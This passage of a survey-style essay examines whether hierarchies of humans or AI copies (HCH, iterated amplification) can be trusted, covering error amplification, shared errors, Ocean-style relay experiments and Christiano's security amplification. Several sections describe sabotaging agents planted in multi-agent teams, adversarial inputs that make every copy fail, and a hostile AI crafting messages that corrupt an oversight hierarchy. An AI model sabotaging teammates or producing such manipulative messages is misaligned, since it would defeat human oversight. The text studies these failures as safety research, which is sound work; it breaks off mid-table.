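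They made a start by multiplying large numbers. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. Copies also voted on the solutions and on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with six digits. This task is closer to Christiano's scheme than the puzzle was, because several splits of a multiplication can be equally good. But those splits must all lead to the same product, so the voters have a definite answer to agree on, whereas two good plans for a drug trial may lead to different trials.

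Longer tasks also make voting by exact agreement impractical. If each copy makes several decisions before anyone compares answers, the chance that two copies make identical choices falls rapidly, and the expected amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by comparing answers after every move.

### Models that call themselves

Since 2025, researchers have also built recursive language models, which hand part of a problem to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy solves its part separately, returns only the answer, and may call further copies (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026). *Recursive Language Models* (2025) found that one level of such calls generally let GPT-5 solve the tasks that other methods solved and some that they did not.

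In theory, much of the benefit of recursion comes from adding levels. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a fixed number of levels offers no advantage in computing power over a model working in a single context, while unlimited depth offers an exponential advantage. The paper acknowledges that mistakes may build up with depth, but notes that a single chain of reasoning of the same length would have the same problem.

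In practice, one extra level has sometimes made results worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of the experiments and found that accuracy dropped when copies could call further copies. When the task was to find an item hidden in a long text, the copies sometimes supplied mathematical and physical constants remembered from training instead of searching. On another task, the model DeepSeek v3.2 took more than twelve minutes over one question, largely because it kept launching new calls to verify answers it already had, which did not make the result more reliable.

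### Teams of AI agents

Larger comparisons have tested how a team's organisation affects its errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Teams had the same total amount of text to reason with as a single agent, so any discussion left less for working on the task. The table shows average results with models from 2025 and earlier.

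| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Rounds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, results joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents debating with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator and direct discussion | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates, since a single agent failed 53% of the time and no team could fail even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows more generally that when *n* agents handle independent parts of a task, the team can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. By the average completion rates, separate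 agents failed about 1.2 times as often as one agent, and agents under a coordinator failed about as often as one agent. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, such as efficiency, the amplification figures did not by themselves predict performance.

The type of task mattered more. In financial analysis, a team under a coordinator completed 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for one agent, because the agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before, and using a team under a coordinator reduced the completion rate from 57% to 28%. One agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the item, while a team used much of its budget discussing who should do what.

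Factual errors did fall, by 22.7% on average, when a coordinator or other agents checked a team's work. That corresponds to an *R* of about 1.3 in Christiano's condition. It would take about nine rounds of equally effective checking to make up for a tenfold increase in failures, and each round would use some of the agents' time.

Other researchers have added faulty agents on purpose, which is closer to Christiano's case of one bad agent among three. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared teams after rewriting some agents' instructions or inserting errors into their messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5% when a higher-level agent could compare several versions of an answer, by 10.5% when the agents worked as equals, and by 23.7% when each passed its work to the next. Some faulty agents stopped sabotaging the work when other agents asked them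 to correct their mistakes. A bad agent that was more capable than the others might be harder to correct.

A coordinator can spread errors as well as catch them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection that initially spreads if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* measures how readily agents adopt an error, *ρ* how strongly the team's layout exposes them to one another, and *δ* how readily they recover. As with *b*·*s* in a consulting hierarchy, the result depends on whether errors spread faster than they disappear. In the teams with a central coordinator, the model fitted best with no recovery, and the error eventually reached every agent.

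Agents also overlook evidence that could have stopped an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. In one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. The study covered only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents noticed such evidence in time.

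Researchers could count the errors in these experiments because they had tests or reference answers. Even then, the count can be misleading when agents discuss each other's work. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip using information that researchers had planted errors in. The AI judge marked agents as wrong when they were reporting a teammate's mistake, so a team could score worse by catching more errors.

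## Mistakes that every member makes

Voting and checking can remove mistakes that members make independently, but not a false belief that they all share, such as the belief that people break down the drug as rats do.

### The limit that shared errors set

Suppose that on a fraction *c* of yes-or-no questions every member gives the same wrong answer, and that on the rest they err independently. If *M* is the chance of a wrong majority on the rest, the majority is wrong overall with probability

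*c* + (1 − *c*)*M*

Adding voters reduces *M* but does not change *c*, so the majority's error rate cannot fall below *c*. Suppose *c* is 5% and each member errs independently on 10% of the other questions. One person is then wrong 14.5% of the time, a majority of three 7.7%, a majority of five 5.8% and a majority of eleven 5.03%.

Voting cannot remove shared errors from any question in a hierarchy, so they build up on the way to the top just as random errors do. In a hierarchy of 121 members, suppose each wrong answer has a 20% chance of making the answer above it wrong, and there is enough voting to remove every random mistake. If shared errors affect 5% of the questions, scattered at random, the top answer is wrong 10.7% of the time. If any single mistake is enough to make the top answer wrong, it is wrong 99.8% of the time. Some debate protocols can tolerate a fixed fraction of wrong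 judgements, but only if shared errors stay within that fraction.

Splitting a question can lower *c*, because someone with a false belief about how rats break down drugs can read a number in a table correctly. The belief still affects whoever decides what that number means for humans.

Comparing members' answers does not reveal these errors. In the group above, a majority vote of eleven members is wrong on about one question in twenty. Two members would disagree on 17.1% of questions, and a manager who assumed that all mistakes were independent would infer from this that each person errs 9.4% of the time and that the majority is wrong on about one question in 4,700. To find the true rate, the manager needs some questions whose answers are known from another source.

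### When unanimous agreement is a warning

Complete agreement can be evidence of a shared fault. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) explains this with the example of a Roman pot found in Britain. Archaeologists want to know whether the pot was made in Britain or Italy, which they consider equally likely. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% of the time for Italian clay. However, one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element to its clay. Tests on those pots are positive 90% of the time, whichever country they came from.

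The archaeologists repeat the test, and every result is positive. The formula in the paper gives these probabilities:

| Positive tests, with no negative ones | Chance that the pot is British |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 62% |

Each test misses the element 30% of the time, so an ordinary British pot would test positive twenty times in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. A pot with the added element would do so 12% of the time. After twenty positive results, the added element is therefore the more likely explanation, and if it is correct, the tests give no evidence of where the pot came from. A mixed result would be much stronger evidence that the pot is British. With fourteen positive tests and six negative ones, the average for an ordinary British pot, the chance that it is British is 99.8%.

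Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In the experiments they drew on, witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and the researchers estimate that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Occasionally a shared bias steers every witness towards the suspect, for example when nobody else in the line-up fits the description. The researchers assume that 90% of witnesses then choose the suspect, guilty or not. If this bias affects one line-up in a hundred, and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable. Even if it affects only one in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

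The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted the defendant in a capital case if all the judges found him guilty. An ordinary capital case had 23 judges. In the line-up model, a suspect identified unanimously by 23 witnesses would be barely more likely to be guilty than innocent.

Unanimity is suspicious only where people would normally disagree. If members are right 99% of the time, twenty of them will all give the right answer 82% of the time, so their agreement is not suspicious. But if reviewers usually split over borderline drug trials and twenty of them all approve one, somebody should ask whether they read the same misleading summary. The result also holds only if the fault makes the evidence worthless. If tests on the unusual pots still came out slightly differently for the two countries, enough tests would eventually settle the question.

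The chance that witnesses share a fault matters more than the number of witnesses, and that chance may be high in HCH or among AI research assistants with the same training.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Members can also share an error because they listened to one another. Suppose two colleagues recommend a coffee shop, but one has never been there and is repeating what the other said. A careful listener would count that as one recommendation.

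*Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make this correction. Participants imagined they had crash-landed on one of two planets. On one, two-thirds of the fish are blue and a third are red, and on the other the proportions are reversed. Over ten rounds, participants occasionally caught a fish, saw how strongly two other players, B and C, favoured either planet, and then gave their own judgement. Players could not see each other's fish.

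In the first experiment, 146 people played with simulated partners who made the same judgements every time. The researchers varied only what they told participants about who could see whose judgements. For participants who were told nothing about this, the evidence favoured the blue planet, and 80% chose it. Others learned that C could see B's judgements. C had disagreed with B anyway, so C had probably caught enough red fish to outweigh B's evidence, which made the red planet more likely than the blue one. Only 34% of these participants chose the red planet.

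The researchers then asked which of several models best predicted each person's judgements. A model that took the other players' judgements at face value, and tended to stick to its earlier answers, was the best fit for 48% of people. A similar model that allowed for who had seen whose judgements was the best fit for 24%. When three real people played together and knew that C could see B, the first model was the best fit for 62% and the second for 10%. In a third experiment, players had to work out for themselves who could see whom, and the two models tied at 29% when C could see B.

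Taking others at face value did less damage than one might expect. In that last case, the model that corrected for dependence favoured the wrong planet, because it was built on the assumption that the other players were making the same correction. The participants favoured the right planet on average, although only 48% chose it in the final round. Fränken and colleagues conclude that simple methods can be "surprisingly robust" when other people are using them too. Their groups had only three players, who could send each other ratings but no reasons. In a large hierarchy, one figure might reach the top by dozens of routes, and counting it dozens of times could do much more harm.

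Telling a member that two answers come from one source may therefore not be enough. It would be safer to merge such answers before the member sees them, or to have a program work out how much weight to give them together.

AI agents can also treat other agents' beliefs as evidence. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), a system of agents had to decide who was to blame for an event that no one witnessed. The study compares agents that could see what others believed with agents that could not. As the researchers removed physical evidence, the agents that could not see others' beliefs more often left the case unresolved. Seeing those beliefs led to 4 additional false accusations when the evidence was best and 60 when it was worst, and it never increased the number of correct verdicts.

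### Answers that persuade their readers

An answer can also do harm by changing how its recipient thinks. Christiano worried about "unreasonably compelling" arguments, which would convince people whether or not they were true. He expected arguments from other people to make a sensible person's beliefs more accurate on the whole, but did not expect the same of arguments from something much more intelligent.

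One critic of HCH argued that a large hierarchy could produce such arguments without outside help. Suppose a member near the bottom ignores the question about rats and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument attached. If the argument is gripping enough, the next person passes it on. Other members will produce such messages too, and people at each level choose which ones to pass on. The messages that reach the top will be the ones people feel most compelled to repeat, even if every member is trying to help.

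The size of the hierarchy makes this worse. The ten-level hierarchy that Christiano discussed with a reader has a billion leaves, each nine levels below the top. If an ordinary wrong answer has a 20% chance of being passed on at each step, it has about one chance in two million of getting from a leaf to the top. A wrong answer so persuasive that 90% of people pass it on has a 39% chance. If ten leaves produced answers that persuasive, and whether each was passed on was independent of the others, at least one would reach the top 99% of the time.

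Checks do little to stop such answers, because the checker has to read them and may well prefer a gripping false answer to a dull true one. The critic added that people tend to leave out evidence against their own conclusions without meaning to. One-sided answers are more convincing, so they also spread further.

It is uncertain what such a message would look like. Another commenter thought it would have to repair itself, so that if someone passed it on slightly changed, the next person's natural reactions would restore it. If so, the message is much more likely to be an exaggerated form of ordinary human behaviour than a string of strange symbols that hypnotises the reader. The commenter also thought that changes to the hierarchy could remove these patterns fairly easily.

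The critic was more hopeful about a hierarchy whose members could run experiments, since testing a persuasive claim about rats on actual rats might show that it was false. The critic also expected, with little confidence, that copies of a person who knew about the danger would watch for it. Most people probably think that an organisation made up of copies of themselves would avoid the failings of real ones, but they are probably wrong.

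### More than one consistent solution

A misleading answer can spread through an endless hierarchy without anyone having thought of it first, which is impossible in a finite one. Suppose every copy gives the same "universal answer" to every question, and anyone who reads that answer repeats it. This fits the definition of HCH, because further consultation changes nothing. Every copy gives the answer because the copy below gave it, and there is no lowest copy that would need some other reason.

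The commenter who raised this objection also gave a less exotic example, in which all the copies might be convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each would accept this because the others reported it, and the lack of a proof would never count against it. The commenter asked whether a practical approximation to HCH would settle on a good solution or a bad one.

Christiano conceded in reply to this objection that somebody has to rule out the bad solutions. He added that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

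A limit on depth helps with this, because members at the bottom must then answer from their own knowledge. Iterated amplification has a similar advantage if it begins with a person answering alone and adds a level in each round, because the universal answer is not present at the start. Under either arrangement, a member can still invent a misleading answer, or training can introduce one.

### Making harmful questions harder to find

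In October 2016 Christiano proposed security amplification to deal with inputs that make every copy fail. Using himself as an example, he said that a group of his copies could cope if one of them occasionally had an irresistible urge to do harm. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, then ten copies who saw it would all do so.

The goal is to make such inputs harder to find. Christiano thought the difficulty of finding them was a better measure than how common they are, because even a very rare one is dangerous if somebody can find it easily. If the search is hard enough, nobody will find one in practice.

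His method, which he called meta-execution, never shows the whole input to any one member. Suppose every member fails when they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". Three members each see only one of the words, and a fourth learns that there is a three-word sentence and can ask the others about each word. Together they can work out that the sentence says somebody is not doing a certain activity, and answer questions about it, without anyone reading the phrase. An attacker would have to find an input that leads the members to put the phrase together themselves, and the members could make this harder by randomly varying how they work.

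Members could handle arguments in a similar way, by considering a question such as "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" instead of reading the argument and noticing whether it feels convincing. Each bracket stands for something the member can ask about but does not see in full.

Splitting questions among members makes the group safer only if small questions are safer than large ones. Suppose that questions below some threshold of complexity cannot make an individual fail, and that questions at the threshold can still be split. Members can then split any harder question until every part falls below the threshold. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than an attack on one person. Developers could train an AI to imitate the group, form a new group from copies of that AI, and raise the threshold again.

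To define complexity, Christiano imagined a person with no harmful intent picking questions at random. If *μ*(*Q*) is the chance that the person picks question *Q*, then

*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*)

so the questions this person is least likely to pick count as the most complex. Half the time, the person picks some other question at random and then takes one of its *N* sub-questions. A sub-question *Q*′ may come from many larger questions, *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, which gives

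*μ*(*Q*′) ≥ (*μ*(*Q*₁) + *μ*(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*

The sub-question is therefore simpler than the original question if the original accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum in brackets. With sixteen sub-questions per question, the limit is 1/32. "When did this happen?" easily qualifies, because people might ask it while investigating many questions, such as whether an event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. A sub-question that repeats every detail of the original does not qualify, because anyone who saw it could guess where it came from. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

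He also suggested how to test whether the simplest questions are safe. Ten people who each wrote a question every thirty seconds could produce about two million a year. He guessed that deliberately looking for harmful questions would turn them up ten to a thousand times as often as picking at random, so the team could find out whether 100 million random questions were likely to include a harmful one. He felt fairly safe relying on a careful person to handle that many, but fairly unsafe with 10³⁰ questions.

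The plan could fail in several ways. A false argument might convince a person, still seem sound when they reviewed how it had convinced them, and seem sound again when they reviewed that review. Splitting the argument up would then never expose it. Christiano found it hard to think of such an argument, and wondered whether one that survived so much scrutiny should be called misleading. Another critic pointed out that a hostile AI outside the hierarchy could search for a message that looks harmless when it arrives and becomes harmful only once members begin to process it.

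A group can also go wrong when each member behaves well. For example, one member asks what the user wants, and another asks which action would best achieve it. Both questions are reasonable, but together they lead the group to pursue a goal by whatever means work best, which nobody decided to do. Christiano thought members would need to understand this danger in advance, and that good sense alone would not protect them. In a later note on his proposal, he wrote that meta-execution clearly cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

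### What members lose by seeing only small pieces

Some thinking doesn't divide into small steps. A person who speaks French and English can usually translate a sentence without being able to say how. If each member is shown only one or two words, nobody can use that skill, and the translation gets worse. Christiano accepted this and wrote that, after enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French at all and could only recommend a dictionary.

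The restriction in effect replaces the original person with a much more limited one, who can answer perhaps the billion most common questions and no others. It remains uncertain whether enough copies of this limited person, working together, could still reach any level of intelligence or would get stuck. Christiano called this a question of universality. The copies would certainly lack some of the original person's knowledge. They might make up for that by learning to use dictionaries, experiments and human experts, but everything they consult is another possible source of harmful messages.

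If the limited person is universal, a finite list of simple questions and answers would be enough to build reasoning of any sophistication. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a set of basic steps that researchers understand, rather than a messier set learned from people.

Smaller pieces make it harder to mislead a member, but they also make members more likely to fail at a question one person could have answered alone. A hierarchy that translates badly because it guards against strange phrases may still be useful for reviewing drug trials, where much of the work is already in numbered tables, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a witness is sincere.

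### Ordinary workers or a designed procedure

People who discuss HCH often imagine different kinds of members. The AI safety researcher William Saunders distinguished three versions. In one, the member is Bob, an ordinary worker hired through an online marketplace for small tasks. He reads each question, thinks briefly and asks whatever questions seem sensible. The case for trusting the result is that Bob means well and reasons as people normally do.

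In another version, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down about 100 million possible questions in advance, with the sub-questions to ask for each and a small program to combine the answers. No people are involved when a question arrives. Saunders also described a version between these two, in which Alice's team writes a manual and Bob follows it. Bob is like a trained translator, who can put any ten-word English sentence into German although nobody could write out all the possible translations in advance. Whether to trust the manual version depends mainly on the team's research, including its experiments with people like Bob.

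Saunders thought that Bob's good intentions were not enough reason to expect HCH to be safe, because ordinary workers could accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. A manual could warn them about this danger.

A manual also changes which errors members share. It can clear up a common misconception for every member at once, and a correction to the manual reaches everyone. But if the manual gives the wrong rule for converting rat doses, every member who looks up the rule will make the same mistake, including those who would otherwise have got it right.

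A reader objected that the stricter versions give up part of HCH's original appeal. Some people had hoped that an AI could learn sensible human reasoning, so that researchers would not have to find and solve every important problem before building it. In the stricter versions, Alice's team has to find and solve those problems first. Saunders partly agreed but noted that Bob can still do things a fixed list cannot, such as understanding a question with a spelling mistake. The less Bob sees of each question, the fewer such mistakes he can notice.

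### Whether human reasoning is a good enough standard

Even a well-designed hierarchy would imitate human reasoning, and some critics doubt that human reasoning is worth imitating. One critic made this objection in a discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's plan to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The critic thought most professional decision theorists hold a mistaken theory of rational choice, and almost everyone is overconfident about almost everything, including morality. The critic asked what reason future historians would give if they said that HCH had nevertheless been a good model for AI.

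In the same discussion, Christiano said that the argument for iterated amplification depends on HCH being good, whereas the recursive reward modelling that Leike favoured depends instead on whether teams of weaker AI systems can compete with a stronger one. Leike framed this as whether a smart AI could slip malicious code past a motivated person who has help from a similarly smart AI. The critic thought that companies should have to show that such claims are true before building the systems, but that in practice sceptics have to show that they are false.

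Defenders of HCH reply that unreliable people can still know their limits. A cautious person who is asked something too difficult might say so and suggest how to make progress, which would be disappointing but harmless. How much this helps depends on whether people doubt their wrong answers. Suppose members share wrong answers to 50 of 1,000 questions and decline to answer 200. If those 200 include 40 of the 50 mistakes, only 1.25% of the remaining answers are wrong. If doubt is unrelated to error, 5% are wrong, the same as if members had answered every question. People hold many of their shared beliefs with complete confidence, so the second case may be closer to the truth for mistakes that every member makes.

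Declining to answer also has a drawback. One proposal would have HCH refuse questions about politics and decision theory, where people reason especially badly. A critic replied that society would then get no help with moral and political progress while its technology advanced quickly. The proposer accepted this for a first system, which would only have to help researchers build a better one.

Another reply is that members could choose safer methods. HCH has as many copies as it needs, so it could devote more than 99% of its effort to avoiding mistakes. The person at the top might give the whole question to many teams, have each take a different approach, and ask others to criticise the results. Sceptics answer that if a person cannot tell an expert from a convincing fraud, their copies cannot either, and somebody still has to decide which team to believe. The person cannot find out by watching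 the teams work, because they would need to know what an important question was to notice that a team had missed it. More criticism from the same person does not lower *c*, but measuring how fast human liver cells break down the drug might.

Developers can also choose and train the members. The "human" in HCH could be a hand-picked team with good software and access to outside advice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people may differ greatly in how well they answer questions, so choosing them carefully could matter. It also predicts that the wording of a question will affect which biases influence the answer. For example, asking someone which of two options they prefer given a particular argument may produce a better answer than asking only which they prefer.

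A varied team has a further advantage over copies of one person, because variety turns most systematic errors into random ones, which voting can remove. Suppose a hospital has three groups of reviewers with different training, and each group shares a mistake on 5% of yes-or-no questions. If the three sets of mistakes are unrelated, a majority of the groups is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The errors that remain are those common to all three groups, such as a mistake that appears in every pharmacology textbook.

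## Context lost between people: the argument and the experiments

A hierarchy can also give a wrong answer even when every answer passed up to the top is correct. This happens when the asker's question or the helper's answer leaves out something the other person needed to know.

### How correct answers can lead to a wrong one

Suppose the drug trial in the hospital example will recruit people with kidney disease, which the physician knows from the application. She asks a colleague whether the starting dose is below the usual limit for a first trial. The colleague asks for the highest dose that did no harm in rats, and the person with the rat table correctly reports 30 milligrams per kilogram. The same page also shows that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, but nobody asked about that. The colleague works out that the usual limit is 0.5 and correctly replies that the planned dose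 of 0.4 is below it. The physician approves the trial.

She should have rejected it. If the volunteers clear the drug a third as fast as healthy people, the limit for them is closer to 0.17, less than half the planned dose. Nobody saw the danger because the physician knew only about the volunteers, the reader knew only about the kidneys, and neither fact was alarming alone.

Voting and checking do little about this. Three people reading the table would all report 30, and a checker who compared each answer with its question would pass all three. By the definition used so far, the mistake counts toward the physician's member error rate, *ε*, because she answered wrongly although the answers she received were right. But a hospital that measured *ε* by testing its staff on separate questions would miss it.

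Telling everyone to report more doesn't solve the problem either. If each of the thirteen members comes across 20 details that might matter, there are 31,200 ways to pair a detail from one member with a detail from another, and perhaps only one pair is dangerous. Whoever divides the question has to guess which details belong together before anyone has found those details.

### Wentworth's case against dividing problems

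The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who also raised the worry about persuasive messages, thinks large hierarchies fail mainly because of problems like this. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He made this case in 2022 in what he called a deliberately one-sided rant, and said his considered views were kinder.

Wentworth's central claim is that good interfaces are scarce. An interface here is the boundary between two people's work, including what each must tell the other for the parts to fit together. Production lines and markets in interchangeable products have good interfaces, but somebody had to find them, and Wentworth thinks people are bad at finding new ones. Anyone who could do it reliably would make a great deal of money, so he takes the continuing troubles of large companies as evidence that nobody can. He is unimpressed by experiments in which researchers choose a task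 that divides easily and fix the division in advance, as in the million-step puzzle.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who asks a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not what the law allows, while the lawyer knows the law but not the business's needs. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he sees no good general solution. He has seen the same problem between product designers who can't program and the engineers who work for them.

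Explaining the whole problem may not be enough. In software companies, he notes, a manager can describe a project in reasonable detail, without dividing it, and the engineers may still build the wrong thing. A question written in English only approximates what the person wants to know.

Defenders of HCH often say that its members would all be trying to help, unlike officials who compete for budgets and promotion. Wentworth replies that most officials are decent people who are trying to help too. Government intelligence agencies exist to inform the person at the top, much as HCH does, and he thinks they work no better than other bureaucracies. He also worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

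A commenter supported him with an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, but spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house one dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. This removed most of the negotiation. Negotiating had been difficult because the housemates had to work out how much an activity was worth to one person and how much its risk mattered to the others, which honesty alone does not reveal.

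Wentworth accepts that people can divide many problems. But he objects that a plan to make AI safe by this method needs them to divide every problem that comes up, and that dividing even one badly could ruin the result.

### Why dividing a problem requires understanding it

An engineer who commented on Wentworth's argument agreed that ten people can design a better device than one. But in the engineer's experience, the ten have to constantly explain things to one another, until their knowledge largely overlaps. For example, the best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and someone who knows only about lasers won't think of that. The engineer expected a project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

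Another critic of HCH described how a single person works on a hard problem. They ask themselves a question, answer it, and use what they learned to ask a better one. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction *c*. After *t* questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of

(1 + *c*)^*t*

A member of a hierarchy with an hour to work might ask 30 questions and receive an excellent answer to each. If each answer increases the member's understanding by 20%, it grows about 240-fold in total. Someone working alone for years might gain only 0.02% from each question, a thousandth as much, but could ask 100,000 questions. Their understanding would grow about 480 million-fold.

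These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that understanding grows like compound interest. If each answer instead added a fixed amount, 30 answers each worth a thousand of the lone thinker's would equal 30,000 questions, much closer to 100,000. The critic prefers the compounding version because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. Someone choosing a present may start with a friend's hobbies, then notice that the friend would choose equipment for those hobbies better than anyone else could, and start looking for something the friend knows less about.

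A member could ask a helper which questions to ask. The critic thought this would rarely work, because the member would usually have to work through the earlier questions to choose the next good one. Finding all the right questions would therefore be roughly as hard as solving the problem.

Answers can lose context too. The critic had spent months writing a series of essays on this subject and believed that one of their main ideas had started as a footnote. A helper who had that idea while answering a narrower question might well have left it out of the reply, and the person who asked would never have known about it.

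### Replies to Wentworth

Members of a hierarchy can exchange more than short questions and answers. In the version of HCH that Christiano came to treat as standard, members can ask the same copy follow-up questions, and a message can include a reference to another copy's work. The colleague checking the dose could then open the physician's application, or ask her who the volunteers were. One defender of HCH suggested that members ask about possible misunderstandings at every step, and look back at the question that led to their own for context.

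The same defender preferred to give the whole of a difficult question to many competing teams, so that one bad division at the top could not ruin everything. On this view, Wentworth's argument shows that HCH would be inefficient, which matters little in an imaginary hierarchy with unlimited labour. It does not show that careful members would give wrong answers instead of admitting they were stuck.

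References let people recover missing context, but only if somebody thinks to look for it. In the kidney example, the question about the dose seemed clear and had a straightforward answer, so nobody had a reason to hesitate. A rule that every member must read everything above them would catch that case, but it would use up the time that dividing the work was supposed to save.

Wentworth made a similar point about the top of the hierarchy. If the first person fails to convey what they want, nobody below can correct the mistake, because only that person knows what they meant. He also objected that defenders met each new problem by proposing another precaution members could take, and he wanted the full list in advance. One defender answered that if anyone could write such a list, there would be little need for people in the hierarchy.

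Some commenters thought Wentworth was wrong to reason from real organisations. One pointed out that economic theories of why firms and markets work badly nearly all assume that people want different things, so most of the inefficiency would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. This commenter was sceptical of HCH for other reasons but thought Wentworth was too confident. Wentworth replied that economists focus on incentives, but that he expected the information in prices to matter at least as much in practice.

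Another researcher noted that an AI hierarchy would consist of copies of one model, so developers could spend a long time on an elaborate way of working together and then give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that anyone whose plan relied on it should say so, and that people should test it now. The researcher also argued that AI hierarchies would be far larger than any organisation. With two sub-questions per member, a hundred rounds of amplification would imitate about 10³⁰ members, who might use methods that no company can. Wentworth answered that organisations usually get worse as they grow, and that he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse at some enormous size.

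The remaining disagreement is about whether capable people would notice what they were missing. The defender was fairly confident that a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and access to its own HCH would find the precautions it needed. Wentworth thought that if the team could not list those precautions beforehand, HCH would not help, because the team would not recognise its own oversights. He admitted that this is equally true of a person thinking alone. He therefore preferred to imitate one person thinking for a very long time, which at least could not do worse than that person. The defender was less sure about iterated amplification than about HCH, because a real training scheme would not have the resources for such elaborate structures.

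### The relay programming experiment

People can try dividing problems in this way, so neither side had to rely entirely on thought experiments. In July 2018, Ought (2018) reported only informal trials in which one person did all the parts. It planned to test how much harder the work became when different people did the parts in isolation from one another. By the end of that year, according to an update by Ought (2018), it had two programs for such experiments. Mosaic made people work through a tree of questions and answers, while Relay let them divide a task however they liked.

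Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to play Relay. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One puzzle asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a problem, then left their notes and code for someone who had not seen it before. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem.

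The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours over 288 turns, an average of about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem. Many relays therefore had little more time than one person would have needed, and only 25 of the 40 had more than five players. The organisers had no comparison group of people working alone, and concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

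In one relay, 41 people had plenty of time, nearly seven hours in total, and made good progress on a problem about the digits of large numbers but never solved it. Their program kept a record of which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. To find the mistake, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, and no one managed that in ten minutes. In another relay, the players' final answer was off by only about one part in a hundred million, but the website rejected it.

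A player later described some ten-page documents with no clear next step, which could take a whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a small task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to label and cross out old notes so that others could skip them, and some spent their turns tidying up and listing what to do next.

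Another participant gave Wentworth a harsher account, in which people kept repeating one another's work, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the problem in a few minutes. Before anyone had played, the researcher who later defended large hierarchies had predicted much the same for easier problems. For a hard problem, the researcher expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long as one person would, but was much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

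Better notes might have helped, but more explanation is not always useful. The organisers cited a laboratory study in which each person tried to find a better way to use a tool and could pass only limited advice to the next person. Advice about why the tool worked sometimes made the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

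By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week in total on Ought's experiments. Ought had also changed the task from solving a problem in pieces to judging pieces of an argument that somebody else had written. Judging an argument this way may be easier, because an expert who has read everything decides how to divide it.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested this with film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using a few smaller claims supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

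Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was. Some saw a smaller claim with its quotations, and others saw the smaller claims and judged whether the main claim would follow if they were all true. No judge saw the review itself. If the judges found any step unconvincing, Ought counted the whole argument as rejected.

The main analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The table compares this method with showing judges only the claim, and with showing them the claim and one set of quotations.

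| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims judged correctly |
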